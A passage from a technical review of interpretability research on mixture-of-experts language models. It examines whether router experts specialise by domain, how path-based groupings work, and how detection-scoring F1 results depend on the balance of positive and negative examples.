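They excluded digits, names and other tokens that a classifier could not confidently assign to a language. Then they trained the model in 98 configurations, varying the balancing method, its strength and the number of text sequences used to measure balance.

When the method measured balance within single sequences, raising purity made expert use less even. When it measured balance across 16 or 64 sequences, a model could have both high purity and fairly even use. The choice of balancing method mattered much less than the number of sequences. Limits on each expert's capacity also reduced purity, because the model dropped tokens when too many from one language arrived together.

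Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this effect. Suppose each hidden state in a batch is μ + ξᵢ, where μ is shared by all the tokens and ξᵢ is specific to one. In a simplified model with small scores, they prove that minimising the load-balancing loss makes Wμ, the contribution of μ to the experts' scores, approximately the same for every expert. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their ranking, so μ no longer affects the routing. If every token in a batch comes from medical text, μ may include whatever marks the text as medical, and training then removes its effect on the routing.

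The load-balancing argument therefore works when the training software measures balance over a narrow range of text. It is less clear whether this applies to the models Lasy and colleagues studied. They note that OLMoE's training batches contained 4 million tokens, which is enough to cover many domains. But Falke and colleagues point out that training software often measures balance only over the tokens on one device, which may come from a single sequence. OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

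Even where the argument applies, it counts only against the claim that an expert's tokens come from one domain. An expert that received the commas from every document would have tokens from many domains, but they would still form one easily described class.

Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that reserved four experts for each language. When they applied this rule to the roughly half of tokens most clearly tied to a language, the model predicted text better than with any learned router they tested. Grouping related text evidently helped here, despite any interference. But this layer had enough experts to give every language its own, whereas Lasy and colleagues' hypothesis concerns layers with far more categories than experts. The result is still some evidence against the interference argument, because Korean itself contains many smaller categories.

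### Counting the clusters in an expert's features

Lasy and colleagues tested the union claim on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE with sparse autoencoder features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable kind of input. Their test worked as follows:

1. For each expert, estimate how much each feature raises its score above the score it needs to be selected. Prefer features that do this mainly for tokens that reach the expert.
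2. Assign each feature to at most one expert, and keep the 20 strongest for each.
3. Have a language model describe every feature from the passages that activate it most.
4. Turn the descriptions into vectors with a small text-embedding model, and sort the vectors into about 50 clusters.
5. Count how many clusters each expert's 20 features occupy.

If an expert had one domain, Lasy and colleagues reason, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features had nothing to do with each other, they would be scattered at random. With K clusters of equal size, the expected number of occupied clusters is:

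K (1 − (1 − 1/K)²⁰)

For 50 clusters this gives about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert's features have somewhat more in common than randomly selected features but cover many unrelated subjects.

The same features could occupy very different numbers of clusters if the total were not 50. Features assigned at random would occupy an average of 8.8 clusters out of 10, or 19.1 out of 200. Lasy and colleagues chose 50 using the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well separated clusters are. But clusters that separate the descriptions well need not match anyone's idea of a domain. The paper's example of a broad domain is medicine, which contains anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. These could easily form three of the 50 clusters, and an expert devoted to medicine would then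 fail the test.

A count of 1 is therefore too strict a prediction for the one-domain claim. A researcher could get a fairer prediction by taking 20 features that are all plainly about medicine and counting their clusters in the same way. That count would probably be well below 11, but that needs to be checked.

The random figure of 16.6 clusters also has a weakness, because it is calculated for clusters of equal size and real clusters vary. If five clusters each contained 10 per cent of the features and the other 45 shared the remaining half equally, 20 random features would occupy about 13.4 clusters. Much of the gap between the experts and a random selection could therefore come from differences in cluster size. Drawing random sets of 20 from the actual features would give the right comparison.

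Assigning each feature to only one expert may raise the count. If four experts all handle code, the rule divides the code features among them, and whatever else each expert responds to fills the rest of its 20 places. gpt-oss-20b's autoencoder has enough features, with 131,072 for 32 experts, but the rule removes those that an expert shares with others, and these may include the ones that made its input look coherent. The rule could also lower the count by removing general features that have little to do with an expert's main subject. Repeating the test with shared features allowed would show how much the rule matters.

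A more basic difficulty is that several features can be active for the same token. One closing bracket can activate features for punctuation, formulas, scientific papers and the end of a nested expression. Their descriptions might fall into four clusters, although they all describe the same group of brackets. In the version of the gpt-oss-20b autoencoder that allows the most active features, 128 are active for every token. The union claim requires features that are active for different tokens, and counting clusters can't show whether they are. Lasy and colleagues also found that they could generally predict routing better when they kept more of a token's active features. They treat this as support for their hypothesis, but it would also happen if each route depended on several properties of the same token.

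A researcher could settle this by checking how often an expert's features are active together. If the features for bruises and diodes are never active for the same token, the expert receives separate groups of tokens. The check would also test the interference argument, under which features sharing an expert should rarely occur together.

The count also gives every feature equal weight. Suppose 90 per cent of an expert's tokens are closing brackets, and a few rare words account for most of its 20 features. The test would yield many clusters, although "closing brackets" describes nearly everything the expert receives. For an expert like this, the share of tokens in each cluster matters more than the number of clusters.

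### Comparing an expert's sources

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and source, they calculated the same ratio to the base rate as for the word lists.

The ratios clustered around 1 in all three layers examined. If experts specialised by source, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high, up to a limit of 8 for an expert that receives one token in eight. Some experts did strongly favour code from GitHub or papers from arXiv.

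This comparison is better evidence against the one-domain claim than the cluster count, because it uses the tokens directly, without an autoencoder. But it applies only to domains that match the Pile's divisions. As Lasy and colleagues acknowledge, an expert for chemistry could receive tokens from papers, patents and web pages without receiving an unusually large share from any of them. The comparison also can't distinguish between the two remaining claims, because an expert for commas and an expert for twenty unrelated groups could both have ratios close to 1 for every source.

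### Similar hidden states receive similar scores

Wang and colleagues approach the question from the router's formula, which gives similar scores to similar hidden states. To make this precise, let Π be an operation that keeps only the part of a hidden state lying along the data's main directions, the few directions that account for most of the hidden states. Then, for any two tokens i and j:

‖W hᵢ − W hⱼ‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

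The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. On the right, ‖WΠ‖ is the most the router can magnify a difference along the main directions, and ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ is the size of that difference for these two tokens. The last term covers all the other directions, where the hidden states usually differ little. So if two tokens' hidden states are close together, their scores must be too.

Examples with similar scores usually go to the same experts, but not always. If the fourth and fifth experts have scores of 2.01 and 2.00, a tiny change in the scores can swap their order.

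The bound also doesn't rule out similar scores for different hidden states. For example, if the hidden states for bruises and diodes are perpendicular unit vectors a and b, and expert 5's row of W is a + b, both receive a score of 1 for that expert. Wang and colleagues describe similarity as both necessary and sufficient for similar use of experts, but their bound supports only sufficiency. So do their plots of token pairs from five models, in which dissimilar tokens sometimes had similar scores.

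A linear router therefore keeps close neighbours together but can also combine groups that are far apart. The union claim describes this arrangement, although the formula doesn't require it. Keeping neighbours together can also explain why texts from different domains tend to use different experts. When Wang and colleagues compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones, pairs from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same one. An expert can favour mathematics simply because mathematical tokens lie near each other.

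Whether such a group has a recognisable subject depends on what the model treats as similar. Wang and colleagues tested this with 60 models' solutions to 30 mathematics competition problems. They compared the experts that each solution used in three mixtures of experts. For each solution, they took the smallest set of most-used experts that made up 80 per cent of the selections. They then divided the number of shared experts by the number of distinct ones, as in the comparison of "bank".

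Solutions overlapped by about 60 per cent when different models solved the same problem, and by about as much when the same model solved different problems. The overlap was much higher only when both the problem and the model were the same. A model's writing style apparently affected the routing as much as the problem did.

The figure of 60 per cent means little unless we know how much overlap to expect by chance. If each solution used a random 80 per cent of the experts, two solutions would overlap by about 67 per cent, and if each used a random half, by about 33 per cent. The experiment also used only mathematics, so it gives reason to doubt labels such as "number theory", but an expert for mathematics in general could still exist.

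In one experiment, the routing of a prompt was a poor guide to the routing of the answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned mixture of experts, pairs of related requests, such as requests for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to process both prompts in a pair. During generation, the similarity in routing stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others, and the prompts gave no indication of which pairs would diverge.

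In an extreme case, the late layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. To see how general this was, Wang and colleagues kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, those most active on a single paragraph. The model's loss rose by less than 10 per cent on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially on generated answers.

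Late hidden states may represent the output the model is about to produce more than the text it is processing. Many of gpt-oss-20b's answers begin the same way, which could explain why unrelated prompts used the same experts. An instruction-tuned model that doesn't write out its reasoning first did not show a comparable effect.

A researcher who replays only documents or prompts may therefore get a list that doesn't represent what the expert processes during generation. She should also record generated text, and describe it separately from the replayed text before deciding whether expert 5's examples have one subject.

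### Experts that favour a language

Some experts clearly respond more to certain kinds of input. Lasy and colleagues cite Bandarkar and colleagues (2026), who found experts in multilingual models that respond more to particular languages, and other studies that link groups of experts to tasks such as writing code. Lasy and colleagues argue that these findings show an expert helps process a language or perform a task, but not that it does nothing else.

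An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose Spanish makes up 2 per cent of a collection and an expert receives 12.5 per cent of all tokens, including 60 per cent of the Spanish ones. The share of its tokens that are Spanish is:

0.60 × 0.02 / 0.125 = 0.096

More than 90 per cent of this expert's input is in languages other than Spanish, so the label "Spanish expert" would be wrong for most of it. Spanish tokens are still 4.8 times as common at this expert as in the whole collection, so the expert would stand out in any comparison of languages, and removing it might well damage the model's Spanish.

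Lasy and colleagues expect this to be the usual situation, but it isn't inevitable. Falke and colleagues trained models on text divided equally among eight languages, with four experts per language in the layer. When balance was measured over many sequences, some of these models came close to having separate experts for each language, at least for tokens that clearly belonged to one.

An expert's examples may also be more likely to share one subject when the model has more experts. Chaudhari and colleagues mention Monet, a language model with far more experts, some of which specialise in subjects such as chemical compounds or electromagnetism. gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts in each layer, so each one has far more to cover.

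## Describing whole paths instead of single nodes

An expert that receives brackets, surnames and days of the week has no single subject, but its tokens may separate in the next layer. Suppose the three groups are equally common at expert 5 in layer 3, and the router in layer 4 sends expert 2 90 per cent of the brackets but only 10 per cent of each of the other two groups. Brackets then make up 82 per cent of the tokens that pass through both experts. If layer 5 separates the groups equally well, their share rises to 98 per cent.

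Ye and colleagues accept that single experts are polysemantic, as Lasy and colleagues also concluded, and propose describing paths instead. A researcher can group an assignment record by path as follows:

1. Choose a band of consecutive layers, such as 8 to 16.
2. For each token, keep only the top-ranked expert in each of these layers.
3. Join the expert numbers into a key, such as 5-2-7 for a band of three layers.
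4. Sort the tokens by key and fetch their passages.

Each token has exactly one path through the band, so the groups don't overlap, like the leaves of a decision tree. In gpt-oss-20b, however, the key omits three of the four experts that process each token in a layer. It also changes whenever two leading experts with nearly equal scores swap places. If rounding left the top expert unchanged 95 per cent of the time in each layer, independently of the other layers, it would leave a nine-layer path unchanged only 63 per cent of the time.

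### The part of the hidden state that affects routing

Ye and colleagues explain why paths might be easier to describe than experts by splitting each hidden state in two:

h = h_readable + h_blind, where W h_blind = 0

The readable part is the combination of the router's rows that comes closest to h. The blind part is the remainder, which is at right angles to every row and so has no effect on the scores. For example, if h is (2, 5, 7) and the router's rows are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the scores are 2 and 7. The readable part is (2, 5, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 7). Replacing the last number in h with 100 would change neither score, but the chosen expert would receive the new value.

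The readable part can have no more dimensions than the router has rows, which in gpt-oss-20b is at most 32 of 2,880. Ye and colleagues found that routers depend heavily on a small share of the hidden state's numbers. Probes trained on the 2 per cent of numbers with the largest average size predicted the top-ranked expert correctly about 30 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the model and layer. Probes trained on a random 2 per cent were correct at most 6 per cent of the time.

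They also trained probes on each part of the hidden state to predict the top-ranked expert in the same layer and in the next one. The approximate results for six models were:

| Part given to the probe | Expert in this layer | Expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Blind | 67% | 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that experts use the blind part to prepare the next router's input. Each router then sorts tokens by a different property, so a series of coarse choices can combine into a precise one.

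The 99 per cent only confirms the split, because the router computes its scores from the readable part. The 35 per cent is less than the blind part achieves, but Ye and colleagues go too far in calling it almost no information, since guessing among 32 equally used experts would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The 67 per cent also shows that the two parts contain some of the same information, even though only one of them affects the current choice.

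Ye and colleagues found that the readable part changes much more between adjacent layers than the blind part does. Some of this change comes from the method, because two routers with different rows would pick out different readable parts even from an identical hidden state.

Language and position in the text, like token identity, were easier to recover from the blind part, especially in the middle layers. However, the two probes were not equally matched, because the blind part in gpt-oss-20b has at least 2,848 dimensions, about 90 times as many as the readable part. Comparing the readable part with 32 random directions would show whether it contains unusually little information about the words themselves.

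### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped the tokens by their top-ranked experts in layers 8 to 16. In these layers, the readable part contained the least information about language and token identity.

The groups that Ye and colleagues print combine different words with related meanings. One contains "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contains "cholesterol", "sugar", a Chinese word for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. A third contains Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of the computer company Lenovo. A word list for one of these paths would be much easier to label than the list for expert 2 in layer 12, which includes bruises, brand names and diodes. Ye and colleagues describe these groups as representative of thousands of others, but don't report how many paths they found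 or how many tokens each contained.

The colon in Qwen3-30B-A3B is the reverse case, since a single token took different paths depending on its use. Language models wrote the sentences for this experiment, with a similar number for each use. The samples that Ye and colleagues print for type annotations are all code, while those for introductory colons are all ordinary prose, so the routes could reflect the kind of surrounding text as well as the colon's function. Testing the colon in a time of day inside a code comment would help separate the two.

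To find out where the similarity within groups comes from, Ye and colleagues ran a separate comparison:

1. In each layer from 8 to 16, sort the tokens into 32 clusters by their readable parts.
2. Group the tokens that fall into the same cluster in all nine layers.
3. Repeat both steps with the blind parts, and again with the full hidden states.
4. Draw 100 groups of each kind, discard those that an automated rater finds uninterpretable, and count the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

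| Basis of the clusters | Distinct tokens among ten |
|---|---|
| Readable part | 4.3 |
| Blind part | 1.1 |
| Full hidden state | 1.4 |

These groups come from clusters, not from the experts that the tokens visited. Ye and colleagues had to use clusters because only the readable part determines the routing, so exact paths exist only for that part. The figure of 4.3 therefore does not measure the variety within real paths.

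At least 95 per cent of each kind of group passed the rater's screening, but the kinds differed in how many distinct tokens their groups contained. The blind part mostly produced groups of one repeated token, which are easy to interpret but tell a reader little. The readable part more often grouped different tokens that had something in common. Some of this variety may be superficial, since tokenisers commonly treat "Exhibition" and "exhibition" as different tokens.

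### How many examples each path receives

Uniform groups come at a price, because each additional layer multiplies the number of possible paths by the number of experts. For gpt-oss-20b, with 32 experts per layer and 10 million tokens, the figures are:

| Layers in the band | Possible paths | Average tokens per possible path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 312,500 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 9,766 |
| 3 | 32,768 | 305 |
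| 4 | 1,048,576 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 33,554,432 | 0.3 |
| 9 | about 35 trillion | 0.0000003 |

10 million tokens could occupy at most one in 3.5 million of the nine-layer paths, even if every token took a different path. If routers chose at random, probably only one or two pairs of tokens would share a path. Thousands of groups of tokens with shared paths are therefore good evidence that routing is far from random. But those groups may contain only a small part of the text. For instance, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens would cover 1 per cent of it.

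Gu and colleagues counted the paths in a smaller model with 24 layers of 16 experts. They followed 7.18 million tokens through all the layers and found 6,263,708 distinct paths, or about 1.15 tokens per path. There were only about 0.92 million more tokens than paths, so at most 0.92 million paths had more than one token. At least 5.3 million tokens, about three-quarters of the total, therefore had a path to themselves, which makes each of those groups perfectly uniform but leaves nothing to summarise.

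Gu and colleagues found that some paths are much more common than others, which is evidence that the router concentrates tokens on certain paths. They emphasise that tokens occupy a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²⁹ possible paths, but this is weaker evidence because it would be true of any sample of 7 million tokens, however evenly the router spread them. They also drew word clouds for selected paths and found some that mainly handled punctuation, people's names, expressions of time, or verbs such as "said" and "explained".

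The effective number of paths, calculated with the same exponential formula as the effective number of experts, was 4.8 million. This estimate can't exceed the number of tokens in the sample, 7.18 million, so it could be much higher for a larger body of text.

A researcher can use different bands for different tokens. She can sort expert 5's tokens by their expert in the next layer, then by their expert in the layer after that, and so on, and stop splitting a group once it has a clear subject or falls below, say, 100 tokens. Common kinds of text would then get longer paths than rare kinds.

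### Models built to use fewer paths

Gu and colleagues also designed a model, PathMoE, to make tokens share paths more often. Each block of four consecutive layers uses a single set of router weights. Hidden states change only gradually from layer to layer, so the shared router tends to make similar choices throughout the block. Because expert numbers are arbitrary, the researchers first matched up the experts in adjacent layers. Tokens stayed with the corresponding expert from one layer to the next 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for separate routers.

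The number of distinct paths fell to 5,109,282, or about 1.4 tokens per path. By the same reasoning as before, at least 42 per cent of tokens still followed a path that no other token took. The model with shared routers averaged 49.62 per cent on eight tasks, against 47.53 per cent for one with separate routers. Part of the gain came from training without a load-balancing loss, which raised the score of the model with separate routers to 47.98 per cent.

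In a stricter experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a PathMoE model for 5,000 of its 400,000 steps, listed its most frequent paths, and allowed only those paths for the rest of training.

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 46.22% |
| 100 | 48.18% |
| 500 | 48.86% |
| All | 48.71% |

With 500 paths, 10 million tokens would give each path an average of 20,000 examples, enough for word counts and random samples. The experiment suggests that many of the millions of paths in an unrestricted model are interchangeable, at least for accuracy on these tasks, though it doesn't show that such a model uses only about 500. If so, exact matching separates tokens that belong together, and a researcher might get larger groups that are almost as uniform by merging paths that differ in only one layer.

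### Predicting parts of speech from paths

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested how well a token's path predicts its part of speech. They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and trained a small neural network to make the prediction using only the identities of the experts that had processed the token. Accuracy ranged from 75 per cent for OLMoE to 89 per cent for Phi-3.5-MoE. Keeping only the top-ranked expert in each layer lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the simpler definition of a path loses little information for this purpose.

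A much simpler method, guessing each word's most common part of speech, did better, with 91 per cent accuracy. Antoine and colleagues point out that their network had a harder task because it was not given the word. But it may have identified the word from the path. They split the data by token, so the training set could include other occurrences of a word, and even other pieces of the same occurrence. The network could then have learned that certain paths belong to "company" and that "company" is a noun, in which case its accuracy would not show that the routing depends on grammar.

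In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token sequences from expert selections alone. This is compatible with the finding that routers in the middle layers receive little information about token identity, because Ye and colleagues found such information in the earliest and last layers, and a decoder can also combine weak clues from many layers and neighbouring tokens. A better test of grammar would use words such as "record", which can be a noun or a verb, and keep every occurrence of the tested words out of the training set.

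### Whether small groups would look uniform anyway

Cutting data into small pieces doesn't by itself make each piece uniform. A random tenth of expert 5's tokens would still be about one-third brackets. But many ways of dividing text would separate brackets from surnames, and routing is only one of them.

The router's formula is a reason to expect uniform groups. Wang and colleagues proved that tokens with similar hidden states receive similar scores, so two tokens whose hidden states stay similar through nine layers will often share a path. Such tokens would also resemble each other in a network without routers.

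Paths can also be drawn through a network that does no routing. In *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021) clustered the activity in each layer of an image network and estimated how often each cluster led to each cluster in the next layer. They then kept the connections that were frequent and more common than their base rates would predict. In one readable example, clusters for a monkey's eye and face led to a cluster for the whole face.

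The control for a study of paths is therefore a set of equally small groups formed by clustering hidden states:

1. Group the tokens by exact path and keep the groups with at least 20 tokens.
2. Cluster the full hidden states from the same layers into groups of the same sizes.
3. Form a third set in the same way from 32 random directions in the hidden states.
4. Have a rater judge all the groups without knowing how each was formed, and count the distinct words in each.

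If the hidden-state groups are as uniform as the path groups, the uniformity comes from dividing the data finely, not from anything special about paths. The third set would show whether reducing the hidden state to a few dimensions is enough to group different words together.

The cluster comparison by Ye and colleagues comes close to this control, but it did not match the groups' sizes or use exact paths. Groups based on full hidden states passed the screening about as often as those based on the readable part, which suggests that much of the uniformity comes from fine division. The greater variety of words is better evidence that routing contributes something, because a group that includes "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents brings tokens together despite large differences between them. Matching sizes matters here too, since a larger, looser group would tend to contain more distinct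 words.

The nearest published comparison of routing with hidden states concerns whole sentences. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, represented each sentence by the routing weights of its last token in every layer, and also by that token's final hidden state. The two representations produced quite different clusters, with an agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance. Hidden states were better at reproducing groups with known labels in all three models tested, scoring 25.87 against 17.53 in DeepSeekMoE, for example. Without a special prompt, routing weights were better at judging how similar two sentences were in two of the three models. Routing evidently isn't just a copy of the final hidden state, but these results give no reason to think it sorts text by subject more cleanly.

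*Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) reports a less favourable result. In a set of science questions, those with similar meanings formed clear clusters in a plot of their embeddings, but their routing weights were scattered. This can happen even if the tokens on every path are uniform in meaning, because tokens with one meaning may be spread over many paths. For example, the label "times of day" could fit all of a path's colons even if most colons in times of day take other paths.

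A path description also doesn't answer the researcher's original question about expert 5. In a nine-layer band of gpt-oss-20b, about 1.1 trillion possible paths pass through each expert, which applies the same weights to the tokens on all of them. To describe the expert, she would have to combine the descriptions of its paths, which could again give her a list of brackets, surnames and days of the week.

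## Testing whether a description predicts which examples arrive

A description of an expert or a path predicts how text that nobody has looked at yet will be routed. If expert 5 receives closing brackets in formulas, the router should send it such brackets from papers the researcher has never opened and send most other tokens elsewhere. Her fourth premise is that the property named in the description governs the routing. She can test this by hiding the routing of some passages, predicting it from the description alone, and comparing the predictions with the assignment record. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's routing faithfulness. Wan and colleagues applied the same idea to trees by passing unseen kinds of animal through a node they had named for animals.

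### Detection scoring

The usual procedure for language models is called detection scoring. One language model, the explainer, writes the description, and another, the scorer, uses it to make predictions. Lasy and colleagues adapted the procedure from research on sparse autoencoder features. Their version for experts works as follows:

1. Hold out passages that the explainer does not see.
2. For each expert, take 15 passages in which at least one token went to the expert (positives) and 85 in which none did (negatives).
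3. Highlight the routed tokens in the positives and random tokens in the negatives. Draw the number of highlights in each negative from the numbers found in positives, so that a count of highlights gives nothing away.
4. Give the scorer the description and the passages, but not the routing.
5. Ask it to rate from 0 to 4 how well at least one highlighted token, in its context, fits the description. Count a rating of 2 or more as a yes.
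6. Compare the answers with the assignment record and calculate the F1 score.

The share of 15 positives in 100 roughly matches the one token in eight that an average expert receives.

Suppose the scorer answers yes for 20 of expert 5's 100 passages, and 9 of these are among the 15 positives. Precision is 9/20, or 0.45, and recall is 9/15, or 0.60. The F1 score is:

F1 = 2 × 0.45 × 0.60 / (0.45 + 0.60) = 0.51

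With 15 positives, a single passage changes recall by almost seven percentage points, so the score for one expert is imprecise. Averages across experts are steadier, and for gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues average over all 32 experts in each of five layers.

### How RouterInterp selects its evidence

RouterInterp groups an expert's passages by sparse autoencoder feature, so it first has to find the features that affect the expert's selection. Let s₅ be expert 5's score for a token, and let τ₅ be the k-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert 5 if its margin is positive:

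m₅ = s₅ − τ₅

For a feature f, let z be its activity on this token and d its direction in the hidden state. The feature's contribution to the margin is approximately:

c = z (d · ∇m₅)

Here ∇m₅ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state. For example, a feature for closing brackets might have an activity of 2. If each unit of activity raises expert 5's score by 0.3 and the threshold τ₅ by 0.1, the feature contributes 2 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.4 to the margin. If the margin is 0.25, removing the feature would lower it to −0.15, and the token would go to another expert.

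The method then sets negative contributions to zero and compares two averages:

importance = (average c over tokens that reached the expert) − (average c over the other tokens)

A feature that helps expert 5 equally on every token gets an importance of zero. RouterInterp keeps the 45 most important features for each expert, without sharing any between experts. For each feature, the explainer compares passages that reached the expert with passages that did not, then combines the results into one description.

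The importance score ignores the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. It also doesn't account for the fact that removing a feature might change which expert sets the threshold. The autoencoders describe the hidden state before the layer's attention update, but the router receives it after, so the features miss anything the update brings in from earlier tokens.

Lasy and colleagues compared this ranking with two simpler ones by training linear classifiers to predict routing from the selected features. One alternative ranked features by how much more active they are on the expert's tokens than on other tokens. The other used the angle between the feature's direction and the expert's row in the router. The ranking by estimated effect did best in all five layers of gpt-oss-20b, although the three performed about equally well with large sets of features. Using 45 features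 is a compromise between accuracy and length. Going from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description and raised its F1 score by only about 0.03.

### How well the descriptions predict

Lasy and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to score RouterInterp and several simpler methods in the same way. Precision and recall are for gpt-oss-20b, and a dash marks a figure the researchers did not report.

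| Basis of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Summary of routed passages | 0.42 | – | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Summary of frequent word pairs | 0.42 | – | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Short label for the passages with the largest expert output | 0.38 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Lookup in a list of 100 frequent words | 0.30 | 0.34 | – | – |

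The short labels follow the method of Herbst and colleagues. The word lookup needs no scorer, because any highlighted token on the expert's list counts as a yes.

The abstract's main claim is an improvement of about 65 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.49. Lasy and colleagues gave the figure as 57 per cent in one earlier abstract and 77 per cent in another, so the size of the gain probably depends on details of the set-up. The word lookup is also a weak baseline because it uses raw counts, and a list ordered by smoothed log-odds might well do better.

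The summary of routed passages is a fairer comparison than the short labels, because its prompt is nearly the same as RouterInterp's. RouterInterp's gain over the summary is about 18 per cent. The prompt for the short labels limits them to between 3 and 12 words, which is hardly enough to cover bruises, brand names and diodes, so part of RouterInterp's lead over them may come from length alone. A researcher could test this by comparing descriptions of equal length.

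Precision and recall reveal how the descriptions fail. For an expert with exactly the average values, the 100 test passages would turn out roughly like this:

| Basis of the description | Positives found, of 15 | Wrong yes answers, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 10 | 11 |
| Summary of routed passages | 12 | 28 |
| Summary of frequent word pairs | 9 | 14 |

The summaries of passages fit most of what the expert receives, but also a third of the passages it never processed. The summaries of word pairs are narrower and miss more. RouterInterp, which groups the evidence by feature, has higher precision and recall than the word-pair summaries, but higher precision and lower recall than the passage summaries. Lasy and colleagues' statement that grouping improves both measures is therefore true only in comparison with the word pairs.

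A description can also be so narrow that it matches nothing. Lasy and colleagues found that the short labels for 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts scored exactly zero. Herbst and colleagues examined five of their own failures and found that several had overly narrow labels. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages given to the explainer contained the abbreviation "i.e.", and the label was about completing common abbreviations. The expert also received the beginnings of ordinary words, such as "An" in "Answers", and parts of file paths. The scorer was right every time it said yes, but it found only 30 per cent of the positives. In another case, a few passages about Murphy's Law and Socrates led the explainer to restrict the label to philosophical, legal or logical statements. The expert responded to explanations on any subject, and recall was 0.2.

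Even RouterInterp's descriptions leave much of the routing unexplained. The router always makes the same choice for the same hidden state, so randomness isn't the cause. Some of the loss seems to occur when the features are turned into written descriptions. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers using the features' activity predicted the routing of single tokens with an F1 score of 0.73, while the written descriptions scored 0.46 on passages. Because the tasks differ, the gap between the scores doesn't measure the loss exactly.

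The results across layers suggest the same thing. The features predicted routing best in layer 20, scoring 0.79, but the descriptions there scored only 0.45, the lowest of the five layers. The features predicted routing worst in layer 16, scoring 0.44, but the descriptions there had the second-highest score, 0.52. These figures are for autoencoders with 128 active features per token. With 64, there was no clear relation, and five layers are too few to establish one. Still, a poor description score doesn't prove that an expert's routing is disorderly, because the explainer may have failed to describe an orderly pattern.

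OLMoE's higher scores probably have several causes. Lasy and colleagues suggest that its routing is easier to characterise and that its autoencoders reproduce the hidden states more accurately. Another of their results supports the first explanation. A classifier given only the token predicted routing with an F1 score of 0.56 in one OLMoE layer and 0.30 in one gpt-oss-20b layer.

### Why similar descriptions can score above 0.8

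Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most of the experts they tested in three models, including OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues used the same prompt on OLMoE but tested the descriptions differently, and obtained an average score of 0.31.

Herbst and colleagues cut 2 million tokens of text into 62,500 passages of 32 tokens and, for each expert, kept the 40 in which its weighted output was largest. The explainer read 20 of these, and the scorer received 10 others as positives. The 10 negatives were top passages for other experts in the same layer. The positives therefore came from the top 0.06 per cent of passages. A description can predict these well and still fail on the hundreds of thousands of other tokens that the expert receives. In the BERT study, even random directions produced clear patterns among their top sentences.

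The balance between positives and negatives also differed, and F1 depends strongly on it. Let π be the share of positives, and suppose the scorer ignores the description and answers yes every time. It finds all the positives, so recall is 1, and its precision is π. The score is then:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A scorer that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.67 with 10 positives and 10 negatives, where the share of positives, π, is 0.5. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it gets 0.26. A scorer that answers yes at random with probability q has an expected precision of π and an expected recall of q, so its F1 score is about 2πq / (π + q). This increases with q, so a scorer with no information does best by answering yes every time. A score of 0.8 in the study by Herbst and colleagues therefore compares with a baseline of 0.67, and RouterInterp's score of 0.49 compares with a baseline of 0.26.

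The balance can even change which description wins. Let r be the recall and f the share of negatives that wrongly get a yes. With equal numbers of positives and negatives:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

Applying this to the average precision and recall on gpt-oss-20b gives the following estimates.

| Basis of the description | r | f | F1 at 15 to 85 | F1 at 10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
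| Summary of routed passages | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Summary of frequent word pairs | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Yes every time | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

RouterInterp scores highest at the balance of positives and negatives that Lasy and colleagues chose, but the broad summaries of passages would score highest with equal numbers. The summaries of word pairs would do no better than answering yes every time. These estimates are rough because they use averages over experts. The published scores are somewhat lower than those in the fourth column because the average of many F1 scores differs from the F1 score computed from averages. The right balance depends on the researcher's purpose. If she wants to find the few passages in a large collection that expert 5 processes, wrong yes answers do a lot of harm, so the low share of positives is appropriate.

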